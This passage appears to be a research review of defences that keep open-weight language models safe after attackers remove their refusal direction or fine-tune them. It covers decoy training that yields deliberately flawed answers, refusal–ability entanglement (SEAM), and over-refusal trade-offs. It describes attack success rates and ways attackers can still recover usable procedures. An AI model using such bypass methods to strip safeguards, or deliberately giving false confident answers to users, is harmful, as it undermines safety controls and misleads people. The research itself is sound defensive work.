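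Kuo and colleagues proposed training a model to stay safe after a refusal direction is removed. In Llama-3.1-8B, this alone lowered the success rate of direction-removal attacks from 99% to 65%, but left that of fine-tuning attacks at about 77%. With TAR added, the rates were 67% and 43%. So protection against one kind of attack doesn't necessarily extend to another, and even the combined defence often failed.

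### Wrong answers instead of refusals

Russinovich assumes that attackers will remove refusal and tries to make the answers they then get unreliable. During training, the method simulates removing a refusal direction and teaches the altered model to give fluent answers that contain a critical error. The model should behave normally when refusal is intact.

A harmless experiment on Qwen3-14B shows that this kind of link is possible. Russinovich trained the model to begin its replies with a marker phrase only when its refusal direction was missing. Removing a newly computed refusal direction raised the probability of the phrase from 0.55% to 99.98%. With ordinary training, removal instead lowered the probability from 78.31% to 0.14%.

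The full defence met its targets in seven of eight models. In those seven, 51% to 90% of answers to hazardous requests contained a flaw that would make the procedure fail, 27 to 84 percentage points more than in undefended models. In Qwen3-14B, accuracy on school mathematics stayed at 93%, while refusals of harmless requests rose by 3.1 points.

Attackers could still combine many answers from Qwen3-14B to recover a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the test requests, and for considerably more with some other models. Further training on informative harmful data can largely undo the defence, and it fails completely if the original model is already public. A failed procedure may also be dangerous. In one check, 6.9% of the defended models' outputs seemed likely to increase the hazard, compared with 1.3% of naturally flawed answers from undefended models. Russinovich also warns that innocent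 people who use an altered copy could get false answers stated with confidence.

### The costs of entangling refusal with ability

Making refusal and ability depend on the same hub would create new risks. The hub would be a single target for anyone who wanted to disable the model, and accidental damage to it could remove both. A developer might accept this, since a broken model is safer than a capable one that never refuses. But an attacker who wants to keep the model's abilities might be able to leave the hub intact and block only its contribution to refusal, for example by removing the refusal direction. To prevent this, refusal and ability would have to share the hub's connections as well as the hub itself.

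Chua and colleagues tied refusal only to the recognition of harm, so that an attack on one signal has to suppress the other too. An attacker who suppresses both loses little, because a model can write working malware without recognizing that malware is harmful. The method also puts most of its training weight on preserving the model's behaviour on harmless requests, because the researchers think fine-tuning damages ability most easily.

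Entanglement could also make excessive refusal harder to correct. For example, a hospital might want a model to answer more questions about overdoses, but a defence that degrades the model whenever refusal weakens could damage its medical knowledge too. Wang and colleagues tested a similar case by fine-tuning a SEAM model on 2,000 sensitive but harmless requests with helpful answers. Wrongful refusals fell from 16% to 8%, while the model still refused 98% of unsafe requests and its general ability rose slightly. In the undefended model, wrongful refusals fell from 24% to 14%, but refusals of unsafe requests also fell, from 100% to 90%.

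This reply works for SEAM, but partly because SEAM doesn't tie all of refusal to ability. Developers could adjust the model's refusals without triggering the damage, and a patient attacker might look for a way to remove them that also avoids it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that future attacks might pursue a harmful task while preserving the model's other abilities.
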